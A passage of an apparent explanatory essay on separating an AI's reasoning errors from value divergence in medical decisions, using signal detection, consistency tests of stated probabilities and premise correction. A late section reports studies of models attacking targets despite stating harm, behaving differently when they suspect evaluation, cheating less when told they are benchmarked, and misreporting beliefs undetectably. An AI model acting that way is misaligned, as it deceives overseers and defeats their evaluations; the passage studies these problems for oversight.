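Chan and colleagues quantified the two causes with a model in which evidence follows bell curves and each radiologist picks the best cut-off for their own accuracy and preferences. On average, the radiologists treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Giving everyone the same accuracy would remove 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of that in miss rates. Giving everyone the same preferences would remove 29% of the variation in diagnosis rates and have no significant effect on miss rates.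 These percentages depend on the model, unlike the finding that radiologists who diagnose more often also miss more cases.

The model also explains why a less accurate radiologist may reasonably diagnose more patients. When missing a case is worse than a false alarm, someone who can't read the image well has to diagnose more people to be safe. In *Missed diagnoses*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of the researchers work, Gentzkow says some doctors diagnose many patients "because they just aren't sure".

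The effect can be large. Take two decision-makers who both count a miss as nine times as bad as needless treatment, in a group where 20% have pneumonia. With a *d′* of 1.8, the least harmful policy treats 33% of the healthy patients. With a *d′* of 1.2, it treats 53% of them. Both policies treat about 90% of those who are ill. The corresponding values of *c* are −0.45 and −0.68, so a reviewer who compared only *c* would find a difference in caution between two parties with identical values. Comparing *t*, which is 0.10 for both, avoids the mistake. (The pattern can reverse at very low accuracy. If a radiologist learned almost nothing from the image and the disease was rare enough, the best policy would be to diagnose nobody.)

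Chan and colleagues' term "preferences" also covers more than values. A radiologist who misjudges their own accuracy will choose the wrong cut-off, and in the data, this mistake looks the same as an unusual dislike of missed diagnoses. An AI that is overconfident in its readings could likewise seem to have unusual values.

### The same split for language models

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) applied signal detection to the question of when language models act. In their opening example, taken from an existing test of whether a model should call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, often when it should not have.

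A *c* calculated from such a test depends on that test's mix of examples, so Dong and colleagues built their own set of 1,880 questions with a common scale. Each describes a physical situation and asks whether using some tool would be wise. A rule computes the answer. A very dry room is two steps from normal, so a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2, and an industrial dehumidifier that removes three scores −3. In a dangerously wet room the humidifier scores −2 and the dehumidifier +3. The right answer is yes whenever the score, Δ*U*, is above zero. The researchers then fitted a curve to how often each model answered yes:

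$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\Delta U - \tau)}}$$

The slope *a* measures accuracy, since a model that can't tell good uses from bad ones will answer yes equally often at every score. The threshold *τ* is the score at which the fitted curve reaches one half.

Across 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy mostly grew with size within a family. For example, the slope in the Qwen3 family rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Size did not determine the threshold, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models with well-estimated thresholds when step-by-step reasoning was switched off, 18 answered yes less often than the rule warranted.

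Dong and colleagues checked whether this caution was just a tendency to answer "no" by asking 16 models reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the person should go ahead. In four models, this tendency accounted for nearly all of the apparent reluctance. The other twelve were still reluctant once it was corrected for.

Even that reluctance is weak evidence about values, because the questions don't specify how bad either mistake would be. Also, no model said yes reliably more often when the benefit was +3 than when it was +1, and the models accepted actions that left things no better about as often as helpful ones. A decision-maker weighing harms against benefits should have distinguished these cases.

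Still, the two measures can change separately in practice. The researchers altered four models so that they answered yes more readily, and found no significant change in accuracy.

### Small samples and unequal curves

When the outcome is rare, even a long record has few cases for estimating the hit rate. If only 20 patients on the list had pneumonia and AI C treated 15 of them, its hit rate would still be 0.75, but the long-run rate could plausibly be from 0.53 to 0.89. Its *d′* could then be between about 1.2 and 2.3, even if its false-alarm rate were known exactly. That range includes both the doctors' accuracy and AI D's. With 200 pneumonia patients, the range would narrow to between 1.6 and 2.0.

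A perfect score causes a different problem, because *z*(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to each of the four counts (treated and untreated, with and without the disease). With very few cases, though, the result mostly reflects this correction. If an AI treats 2 of 2 pneumonia patients, the adjusted hit rate is 0.83, and if it treats 20 of 20, the rate is 0.98.

The assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide can also fail. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that yes-or-no decisions can't test it. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested it on three small language models by comparing the probabilities they gave to their correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. In every condition, the curve for incorrect answers was narrower, at an estimated 0.52 to 0.84 times the width of the curve for correct answers.

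This matters because unequal curves make *d′* change with the threshold. Suppose the ratio for the doctors is 0.6. If they became cautious enough to cut their false-alarm rate to 0.13, their hit rate would fall to 0.82, and their calculated *d′* would rise from 1.81 to 2.05 even though they were no better at telling the cases apart. AI C, with a hit rate of 0.75 at the same false-alarm rate, would then be less accurate than the doctors after all.

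Graded answers largely separate accuracy from decision threshold. If the AI and the experts both rate each patient from 1 to 6, the reviewer can calculate each side's hit rate and false-alarm rate at every cut-off, then compare their hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. The AI's settings should stay fixed during the comparison. Cacioli expected that raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, would shift only the threshold, but it also changed the measured accuracy.

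### Outcomes missing for the disputed patients

So far the example has assumed that everyone eventually learns who had pneumonia, but once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell. The doctors treated 420 of the 1,000 patients, so the only confirmed cases would be the 20 among the 580 they sent home. The true total could be anything from 20 to 440, and the doctors' hit rate anything from 0 to 95%. The disputed patients, whom the doctors treated and the AI would not have treated, are all in the group whose outcomes are unknown.

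Chan and colleagues also could not tell which of the patients diagnosed with pneumonia actually had it. Patients were assigned to radiologists at random, so each radiologist should have had about the same share with pneumonia, and those who diagnosed fewer patients left fewer outcomes unknown. By comparing groups of radiologists, Chan and colleagues narrowed that share to between 1.5% and 7.3%, and their model estimated it at 5.1%. Their count of missed diagnoses was incomplete because it included only patients who returned to a veterans' facility.

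A test whose result arrives after the decision avoids the problem. Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, studied Danish family doctors treating suspected urinary infections. The doctors had to decide immediately whether to prescribe antibiotics, and the laboratory reported several days later whether the urine contained bacteria. Ribers and Ullrich could therefore see the outcome for treated and untreated patients. They found large differences between clinics in diagnostic skill and in how heavily doctors weighed the risk of spreading antibiotic resistance.

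Ribers and Ullrich's data cover only patients whose doctor sent a sample to the laboratory. Doctors may send samples mainly in doubtful cases, although the researchers present evidence that rapid tests done in the clinic had little effect on which patients' samples they sent. A hospital comparing its doctors with an AI could avoid this selection problem by ordering a confirmatory test for a random sample of patients before treatment starts, regardless of what the doctor or the AI recommends.

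### Facts that only one side saw

A low *d′* can reflect missing information rather than poor reasoning. The doctors may have watched the patient struggle for breath while the AI had only the X-ray and the notes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, call what only the doctors have contextual information and give it as a reason full automation may not be the best policy even with a good AI.

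What doctors learn from seeing a patient can matter more than the patient's records. Ribers and Ullrich separated how much of each clinic's skill came from recorded facts, such as age and past prescriptions, and how much came from seeing the patient in person. On average, the doctors relied more on the visit, and over a third did not use the recorded information at all.

The reviewer can run the comparison twice, first with each side's usual information and then with the same written file for both. If AI D's *d′* rises to match the doctors' on the shared file, the AI lacked facts. If its *d′* stays at 1.20 while the doctors keep most of their accuracy, the AI is using the same facts less well. The doctors' score will probably fall on the shared file, and the drop estimates how much seeing patients in person adds to their accuracy.

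### Could any preferences justify the decisions?

Rambachan developed a test for whether a decision-maker's choices could be justified by some set of values, allowing almost any values. Suppose an AI treats some of the patients who have a fever, and 15% of those it treats have pneumonia. It leaves some patients without a fever untreated, and 30% of those have pneumonia. If the AI applied one threshold to accurate probabilities, everyone it treated would be above the threshold and everyone it left untreated would be below it, so the threshold would have to be at most 0.15 and at least 0.30. No ratio of harms can produce such a threshold, so the AI must have misjudged who was likely to be ill.

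Private information can't explain the AI's treatment choices either. If the AI had noticed something that was not in the records, the treated patients should have been sicker on average than the untreated ones.

Rambachan applied the test to New York City judges, who decide whether to detain defendants before trial and are supposed to consider only the risk that they will not return to court. Whether defendants return is known only for those who were released. But because cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, outcomes under the most lenient judges can be used to set an upper limit on how often defendants detained by stricter judges would have failed to appear. A judge fails the test if some group of defendants the judge released missed court more often than the upper limit for some group the judge detained.

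At least 20% of the 25 judges with the most cases failed, even when Rambachan allowed each judge to weigh the two errors differently depending on a defendant's race and age. The failing judges' beliefs about risk apparently differed too little between very low-risk and very high-risk defendants.

Rambachan proves that the test can never detect an error unless it restricts both which of a defendant's characteristics can affect the judge's values and what the missing outcomes could be. If values may depend on every characteristic, a different threshold for each kind of person can justify any pattern of decisions. In the pneumonia example, an AI that cared much less about patients without a fever would pass the test. If the missing outcomes could be anything, a judge might have predicted correctly for every defendant they jailed. Letting values depend on every characteristic is a milder form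 of the freedom that Armstrong and Mindermann used in their theorem.

With both restrictions, failing the test is good evidence of a reasoning error, whatever the AI's values are. Passing is still not evidence of value divergence, because an AI that underestimates every patient's odds by the same factor ranks patients correctly and will pass.

### When no outcome ever arrives

Many disputes can't be checked against an outcome. Nobody will find out whether it was right to stop treating a dying patient, though they may find out how accurate the AI's survival forecast was. With real cases, a reviewer can often do no more than separate out such forecasts and score them.

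If the experts' own verdict stands in for the missing outcome, *d′* measures agreement with the experts rather than accuracy, and any case in which the AI was right and the experts were wrong lowers the AI's score. Invented cases, like the humidifier questions, do measure accuracy when their answers follow from a rule both sides accept, but they are simpler than the disputes that prompted the inquiry.

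The other option is to measure the AI on decisions with known outcomes and apply the result to decisions without them. Accuracy seems to transfer better than thresholds do. Dong and colleagues compared their measures with four other tests of when to act. A model's accuracy on the humidifier questions predicted its accuracy on three of them. Its threshold had almost no correlation with its threshold on three, and the moderate correlation on the fourth (0.51) came from three unusual models. A change in threshold did transfer, however. When models were trained to say yes more readily to the researchers' questions, they also became readier to act on all six outside tests. A reviewer who knows that a retrained AI has become more cautious about chest infections therefore has some reason to expect more caution elsewhere, though an ordinary update may not have the same effect as training meant to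 change the threshold.

A decision threshold should vary with the stakes. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which people needed more evidence to convict when the penalty was severe. A reviewer should therefore try to carry over the ratio of harms behind the threshold, not the threshold itself, and only after measuring that ratio on several kinds of checkable decision close to the disputed one. If an AI's decisions imply that it treats a missed infection as about three times as bad as needless treatment for chest, urinary and skin infections alike, the same ratio is a fair guess for an infection that no test can confirm. If the three ratios are instead 3, 8 and 1, the reviewer has no single figure to carry over.

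## Asking a model for its probabilities and its decisions separately

The doctors can ask AI C for its probabilities to find out whether its reluctance to treat comes from its values or from underestimating the odds of pneumonia. But the answers help only if the AI acts on the probabilities it states. Researchers can partly check this by collecting the AI's stated probabilities and decisions for many patients and testing whether the decisions could be based on those probabilities.

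### Collecting the two answers

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that a hospital could copy with a few hundred past patients. The doctors give the AI one patient's file in a fresh session and ask for the probability of pneumonia, without mentioning treatment. In another fresh session, they give it the same file and ask whether to treat. They repeat both steps several times for every patient, then add what the hospital later learned about who had pneumonia, which the AI never sees.

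The sessions have to be separate because asking people what they believe can change what they do next, and the same could happen to an AI. Someone who has just said "20%" may feel bound to make a decision that fits it. In a fresh session, the AI has no earlier answer to be consistent with.

### Information that the probability leaves out

If a stated probability is the AI's real belief, it should sum up everything the AI has gathered about whether the patient is ill. Among patients who get the same probability, those the AI treats should then be no sicker than those it leaves untreated. Write *p* for the stated probability, *a* for the decision, and *θ* for the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has pneumonia. The sufficiency test checks whether

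$$\Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p, a) = \Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI gives each of 100 patients a 0.20 probability of pneumonia, that 20 of them have it, and that the AI treats 40. If 8 of the 40 treated patients and 12 of the 60 untreated patients are ill, the rate is 20% in both groups and the AI passes. If 16 of the treated patients and 4 of the untreated patients are ill, the rates are 40% and about 7%, so the AI's decisions used information about who was ill that its stated probability left out. The stated probability matches the overall rate in both cases, so a reviewer who checked only that match would miss the difference.

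An AI can also pass while being badly wrong, because it may hold a false belief and act on it consistently. If it had stated 0.05 for all 100 patients, it would still pass if the treated and untreated patients were equally sick. Even an AI that states random probabilities and makes random decisions would pass, so the doctors also need another test.

### Choices that follow the probability

With only two options, the monotonicity test checks that the share of patients the AI treats does not fall as the stated probability rises. An AI that treats 10% of patients at a stated probability of 0.05, 60% at 0.20 and 30% at 0.40 is not applying fixed values to those probabilities.

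Real decisions often have more options, such as ordering a scan. For each action, let *u*(*a*, 1) be its value if the patient has pneumonia and *u*(*a*, 0) its value if not. The difference, *d*<sub>*a*</sub> = *u*(*a*, 1) − *u*(*a*, 0), is large for antibiotics, small or negative for sending the patient home, and probably somewhere between for a scan. If *q*<sub>*a*</sub>(*p*) is how often the AI chooses action *a* at a stated probability *p*, then for any higher probability *p*′ the test requires

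$$\sum_a q_a(p)\, d_a \;\le\; \sum_a q_a(p')\, d_a$$

As pneumonia becomes more likely, the AI's choices have to move towards actions that have better results if the patient has it.

### Why neither test assumes particular values

An AI's values determine how it turns a probability into a choice, perhaps with some randomness. Once the probability is fixed, the choice can vary only through that randomness, which is unrelated to who is ill. The sufficiency test therefore works whatever the AI's values are. For the monotonicity test, a computer searches for a set of differences *d*<sub>*a*</sub> that fits the choices, and the AI fails only if none exists.

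The search would pass even an AI that treated *fewer* patients as its stated probability rose, because an AI that preferred giving antibiotics to healthy people would do that. This is the mirror image from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and the doctors still have to rule it out by assumption.

Yamin and colleagues prove that an AI passes both tests exactly when some near-rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities could have produced its answers. This broad category includes decision-makers who choose better options more often but not always, and those who weigh an action's value against staying close to a default habit.

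They allow values to depend only on the action and the outcome, not on anything else in the file. Without this restriction, every pattern of decisions would pass, as with Rambachan's test. But the restriction can mislead a reviewer. Suppose an AI gives extra weight to missed infections in elderly patients and also underestimates how often they have pneumonia. At any given stated probability, it would treat elderly patients more often than younger ones, and the elderly patients would have pneumonia more often than it had stated. It would then fail the sufficiency test, which would suggest that it knew more than it had reported, even if it had reported exactly what it believed.

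### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to three models released in 2025: DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings. Two tasks used real records of heart disease and diabetes. The other tasks used probability networks that a specialist had built for children brought in with a fever or for crying. For each of 200 cases per task, the models gave the probability of the condition and, separately, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

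All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers trained a program to predict the outcome from the stated probability, then gave it the model's decision as well. The table shows the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the program's prediction error. If the stated probability were a perfect summary, the decision would not reduce the error. Small negative figures mean that adding the decision made the predictions slightly worse.

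| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

For the stronger models, the gap was small on most tasks but not on heart disease. A hospital therefore can't assume a model that reports its beliefs well on one illness will do so on another.

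The monotonicity results were better. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly moved in a consistent direction as the probability rose. Six more showed no clear violation, and only Llama on fever definitely failed.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with one another. An AI might estimate a patient's chance of pneumonia at 0.20, but at 0.30 if the white-cell count is raised and 0.04 if it is not, and rate the two results equally likely. The last three estimates imply an overall chance of 0.17, not 0.20. The models made larger errors of this kind than a statistical program trained on the true rates, and the models that did well on the other tests did not necessarily do well on this one. So an AI's probabilities may guide its decisions even if they are not fully consistent.

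Rounding alone can cause a small failure of sufficiency, even if the AI isn't withholding information. If its underlying estimates for two patients are 0.17 and 0.23 but it reports both as 0.20, its decisions will contain slightly more information than its reports.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this by treating every answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy reading of one hidden belief. They put 16 questions to nine models about each of 500 cases in three fields:

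- **Kidney screening.** Does this patient, described in a US health survey, have chronic kidney disease?
- **Werewolf.** Is a particular player in this party game secretly the werewolf? The models read transcripts of games that other AI systems had played.
- **Social science.** Which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher average result?

Three of the questions asked for a likelihood, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision under a stated rule, such as a probability threshold, a ratio of how bad the two possible errors are, or the terms of a bet. For example, a rule to screen if the probability is at least 10% should lead to the same decision as a rule that a miss is nine times as bad as a needless screening.

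The researchers gave each case a hidden belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no question *j*, they fitted a curve:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The condition on *β* means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. On new cases, the researchers estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. If a model's answers had no common source, the predictions would fail.

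For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores broadly rose with general capability, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden variable did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so a doctor who uses a strong model loses little predictive power by asking only for the probability.

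The scale of a weaker model's stated probabilities is also unreliable. Many weaker models needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. If such a model states a probability of 0.20 but decides against treatment when the threshold is 10%, the wording may be the cause rather than unusual values. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the researchers plotted, stayed close to the thresholds it was given.

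Some of this coherence shows only that strong models can follow instructions. The prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, and twelve of the thirteen decisions came with a rule, so a strong model could write down a probability, compare it with the rule and answer accordingly. The plain decision, which had no rule, is closer to the doctors' dispute because the model has to supply its own values. The strong models came close to applying a single threshold to the inferred belief there too.

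### Beliefs that shift during reasoning

A model can give different probabilities for the same patient depending on how its reasoning goes. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per field five separate times, without asking for a number. They then took five probabilities from each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

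The two-session procedure can mislead if the AI reasons differently in each session. The AI may arrive at 0.12 in the session that asks for a probability and at 0.08 in the one that asks for a decision. If its threshold for treatment is 0.10, it will seem to have refused treatment against its own belief. Averaging over repeated sessions helps. The doctors could also have the AI reason about the patient once, copy that text into two new sessions, and ask for the probability in one and the decision in the other. Smolin and Wilder found that answers generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when they followed from the same reasoning. The shared text shouldn't contain a probability or a recommendation, because both sessions may repeat it.

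### Training models to apply the costs they are given

A model can agree with doctors on the probability, and on how much worse one mistake is than the other, and still make the wrong decision. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (October 2026) that small models often do this. They tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on 200 cases from fields such as finance, medicine and education. The models first gave a probability from the evidence alone. In a new session, they received the same evidence, were told how bad each mistake would be, and gave both a probability and a decision.

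When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Their probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation could explain when only the stakes changed. If an AI raises its probability of pneumonia after hearing that missing it would be terrible, a difference in values can look like a difference in belief. This is a good reason to leave treatment out of the session used to get the probability.

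Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired each model's own original probability with the decision that probability implied under the stated costs. When the trained models answered directly, the excess shift in their probabilities fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Three of the larger models, trained to write out the calculation, misapplied the costs on fewer than 2% of questions with familiar wording.

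Models trained to answer directly applied the costs about as well in new fields as in familiar ones, but their probabilities shifted two to three times as much in the new fields. When the researchers presented the costs in a form absent from training, such as a bet, these models still contradicted their own probabilities on 16% to 43% of questions.

The training did not make the probabilities more accurate, because the researchers used each model's own estimate as the target rather than the real outcome. A model that wrongly puts the patient's probability at 0.05 would learn to consistently refuse treatment. The training removes one kind of reasoning error, failing to act on one's own estimate, but leaves false beliefs in place.

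The researchers also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence. Before training, models answering directly identified which costs were missing, if any, on only 11% to 43% of questions. After training, they did so on 85% to 99.7%. Many hospitals' prompts probably omit the costs too. Doctors who get a firm recommendation from a small model should therefore check whether the prompt included how bad a miss would be, since the model may not have detected that this information was missing.

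### Outcomes, misreporting and suspicion of a test

Almost all this evidence comes from questions with two possible answers, and the sufficiency test also requires known outcomes. The monotonicity test and Smolin and Wilder's predictions don't require known outcomes, but they still need a clear question of fact. A legal strategy with a dozen possible outcomes would require a probability for each one, and nobody has shown that models' answers are as consistent in such cases.

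A more serious limitation is that a consistent misreport passes every test. Suppose an AI has the doctors' threshold and acts on a third of their odds, but reports the probability they would give. For the disputed patient, it acts on 0.08 and states 0.20. Its answers would match those of an AI that believes 0.20 and considers a miss three times as bad as needless treatment. The AI need not be deceptive, since it could have learned to repeat the figures doctors usually give. Yamin and colleagues accept that passing their tests means only that nobody has yet shown the report to be false.

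A model's actions can also fail to match its stated beliefs when the stakes are high. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated reruns of a security incident, Claude Mythos 5 frequently attacked targets even where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

An AI that suspects it is being tested may also answer differently than it would in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model can consider this without changing its answer. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic,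 which makes the model, has published almost nothing about how much such awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling a model that it is being evaluated changes its behavior. In a small and tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told the related model Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's barely changed. But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that merely telling an AI agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the description was correct.

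These experiments concerned misconduct and safety rules, not medical probabilities. If the same holds in a hospital, the main risk for the doctors is that the AI guesses *what* they are testing. They can use decisions it made in ordinary work, where records exist, and word the request for a probability like any routine question. They can also give it some of the same files in an obvious test. If its decisions differ in the test, those from ordinary work are the better guide to how it behaves.

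### Updating the odds

The starting probabilities for the disputed patient were 0.60 for a reasoning error, 0.25 for value divergence and 0.15 for superior insight. Suppose the AI has passed both tests on past patients and now states a probability close to the doctors' 0.20. The doctors judge that it would state such a probability 80% of the time if its values diverged, and 10% of the time in either of the other cases. These figures are illustrative, and the 10% allows for misreporting and mistakes in applying the costs. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching percentage gives 0.20 for value divergence, 0.06 for error and 0.015 for insight. Dividing each by their total raises value divergence to 0.73 and lowers error to 0.22 and insight to 0.05.

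If the AI had failed the tests, the doctors might use 40% instead of 10%, because the probability it states would be a poor guide to the one it acts on. The probability of value divergence would then rise only to 0.40, and error would still be more likely, at 0.48.

If the AI passed the tests but stated 0.05, a difference in belief would become much more likely, but the doctors would still not know whose belief was right. An AI that had made an error and one that had seen something the doctors missed could both state 0.05, so error would remain four times as likely as insight.

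## Correcting the disputed facts and asking again

Premise correction doesn't rely on the AI's account of what it believes, so it can reveal a consistent misreport that comparing the AI's stated probabilities with its decisions would miss. The doctors replace the disputed fact with an agreed one, ask again, and see whether the conclusion changes. They have to assume that the AI uses the fact they supply, and checking that is most of the difficulty.

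### Five versions of the question

The doctors start with a conversation in which the AI has read the patient's file and advised against treatment. They copy it, add one line, and ask for the recommendation again. They do this about 30 times for each of five versions.

The table shows what two AIs should recommend if they take each line exactly as the doctors intend. One differs from the doctors only in belief, with a probability of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.10. The other differs only in attitude, with a probability of 0.20 and a threshold of 0.25. (All numbers for this patient are illustrative.)

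| Version | Added line | AI that differs in belief | AI that differs in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| Experts' figure | "Assume the probability of pneumonia is 0.20." | Treat | Do not treat |
| Arbitrary figure | "Assume the probability of pneumonia is 0.03." | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| Experts' costs | "Count a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless treatment." | Do not treat | Treat |
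| Plain pushback | "I don't think that's right." | Do not treat | Do not treat |

With the probability stipulated as 0.20, the AI with a threshold of 0.10 switches to treating, because the new figure is above its threshold. The AI with a threshold of 0.25 still refuses, because its own estimate was already 0.20. Stipulating the experts' costs instead has the opposite effect. The second AI treats because its threshold falls to 0.10, while the first still refuses because its threshold was already 0.10 and its own estimate is lower than that.

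The other versions are controls. Neither AI has a reason to treat a patient whose probability is 0.03, so one that does is reacting to the presence of a number. Plain pushback shows how often the AI drops its answer because someone objected. A high arbitrary figure, such as 0.60, is also a useful control. Both AIs should treat at that figure, so one that still refuses is probably not using the figures.

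The doctors can run the same test on themselves. If they would withhold treatment from a patient with a probability of 0.05, they and the first AI disagree only about the probability. If several of them would treat anyway, their recommendation didn't depend on the probability either.

### Reading the results

| Pushback or 0.03 | Experts' figure | Experts' costs | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not treat | Treats | Does not treat | Disagreement in belief: error or insight |
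| Does not treat | Does not treat | Treats | Disagreement in attitude: provisionally, value divergence |
| Does not treat | Treats | Treats | A small difference in both |
| Does not treat | Does not treat | Does not treat | A large difference in both, or the AI is not using what it is told |
| Treats | Any | Any | No diagnosis until the doctors have removed the effect of pressure or of supplying a number |

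The earlier AI with a probability of 0.15 and a ratio of 5 to 1 would switch under either correction. An AI with a probability of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.25 would not switch under one correction alone, because the corrected probability of 0.20 is below its threshold and its original probability of 0.05 is below the doctors' threshold. If neither correction works alone, the doctors should supply both together.

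If the AI changes its conclusion when given the experts' probability, the doctors learn that its refusal depended on its own lower estimate, but not whether that estimate was wrong. An AI that had noticed something the doctors missed would also agree that a patient with a probability of 0.20 needs treatment. Telling error from insight requires checking outcomes, such as test results from many similar patients.

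Suppose instead that the AI still refuses when told to assume 0.20. The doctors judge that this would happen 80% of the time if its values diverged, and 20% of the time if it had either made an error or had an insight. Starting from probabilities of 0.60 for error, 0.25 for value divergence and 0.15 for insight, the updated probabilities are 0.34, 0.57 and 0.09, respectively. If the AI had switched to treatment, they would be 0.74 for error, 0.08 for value divergence and 0.18 for insight.

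Error remains a substantial possibility in the first case because correcting the probability doesn't fix every mistake. An AI that compares the probability with the threshold incorrectly will keep doing so after the correction. Doctors who have already updated on the AI's stated probability also shouldn't simply multiply the two results together, because an AI that fails to act on its own probability of 0.20 may also fail to act on theirs.

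### Supplying a probability can change the weights too

The test assumes that a new probability changes the AI's belief but not how it weighs the outcomes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found that this assumption often fails. They used the same four medical tasks and the same models as in their earlier work on stated probabilities, and again asked for the probability and the decision in separate sessions.

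From each model's choices to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, the researchers estimated the costs that best explained its decisions. Write *c*<sub>FP</sub> for the cost of diagnosing a healthy patient, *c*<sub>FN</sub> for the cost of missing an ill one, and *c*<sub>D</sub> for the cost of deferring. At a stated probability *p*, the expected costs are

$$L_{\text{diagnose}} = (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad L_{\text{rule out}} = p\,c_{FN} \qquad L_{\text{defer}} = c_D$$

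and the model chooses option *a* with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{-L_a}}{\sum_b e^{-L_b}}$$

A computer searches for the three penalties that make the observed decisions most likely. Their ratios show how the model weighs one mistake against another, and their overall size shows how reliably it picks the option with the lowest expected penalty. For example, if two options have expected penalties of 0.8 and 0.6, the model would pick the lower one 55% of the time. If they were 8 and 6, it would pick the lower one 88% of the time.

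Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state the relative costs themselves, once for the task in general and once for particular patients. The table shows how often a model's decision was the lowest-cost one under each set of costs. For the last column, the researchers gave the model the true probability and estimated its costs again.

| | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs estimated from decisions | Costs estimated from decisions, true probability supplied |
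|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 90% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 91% |

The costs the models stated matched their behavior poorly, and all the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a miss was than a false alarm. Some of the gap may come from the wording. The researchers asked what the costs *should* be, but for the decision they asked whether the patient was "likely" to have the condition. A model could think a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and still answer that a patient with a 20% chance of being ill isn't likely to be. Doctors can avoid this ambiguity by asking whether to treat.

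When the prompt specified how bad each mistake was, the estimated ratios usually moved toward the target, but many stopped short or overshot, and some moved away from it. Ratios for GPT-5 at high reasoning were the most likely to land close to the target, and those for DeepSeek R1 were the most likely to move away. Newer models may do better, as GPT-5.6 Terra did when Smolin and Wilder tested it.

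The most important result for premise correction came from giving the models the true probability. For each combination of task, model and benchmark costs, the researchers calculated how much harm the model would avoid if it adopted the true probability and kept its old costs. The correlation between the predicted and actual improvements was *r* = −0.26, where 1 would mean that the two rose together in a straight line and 0 that they had no linear relation. Larger predicted improvements went with slightly smaller real ones. When the researchers also replaced the old costs with ones estimated from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75.

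The second prediction took its costs from the same decisions whose results it was predicting, so the 0.75 shows that a change in costs describes the new behavior well but doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it. The first prediction's failure matters more here because premise correction also assumes fixed costs.

The models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. This happened even when the probability was the model's own estimate from another session. The prompt's phrase "has been estimated" may be one reason, since it could suggest that someone had already assessed the patient and that further tests would add little. If so, part of the apparent change in values was a change in belief about what deferring would achieve.

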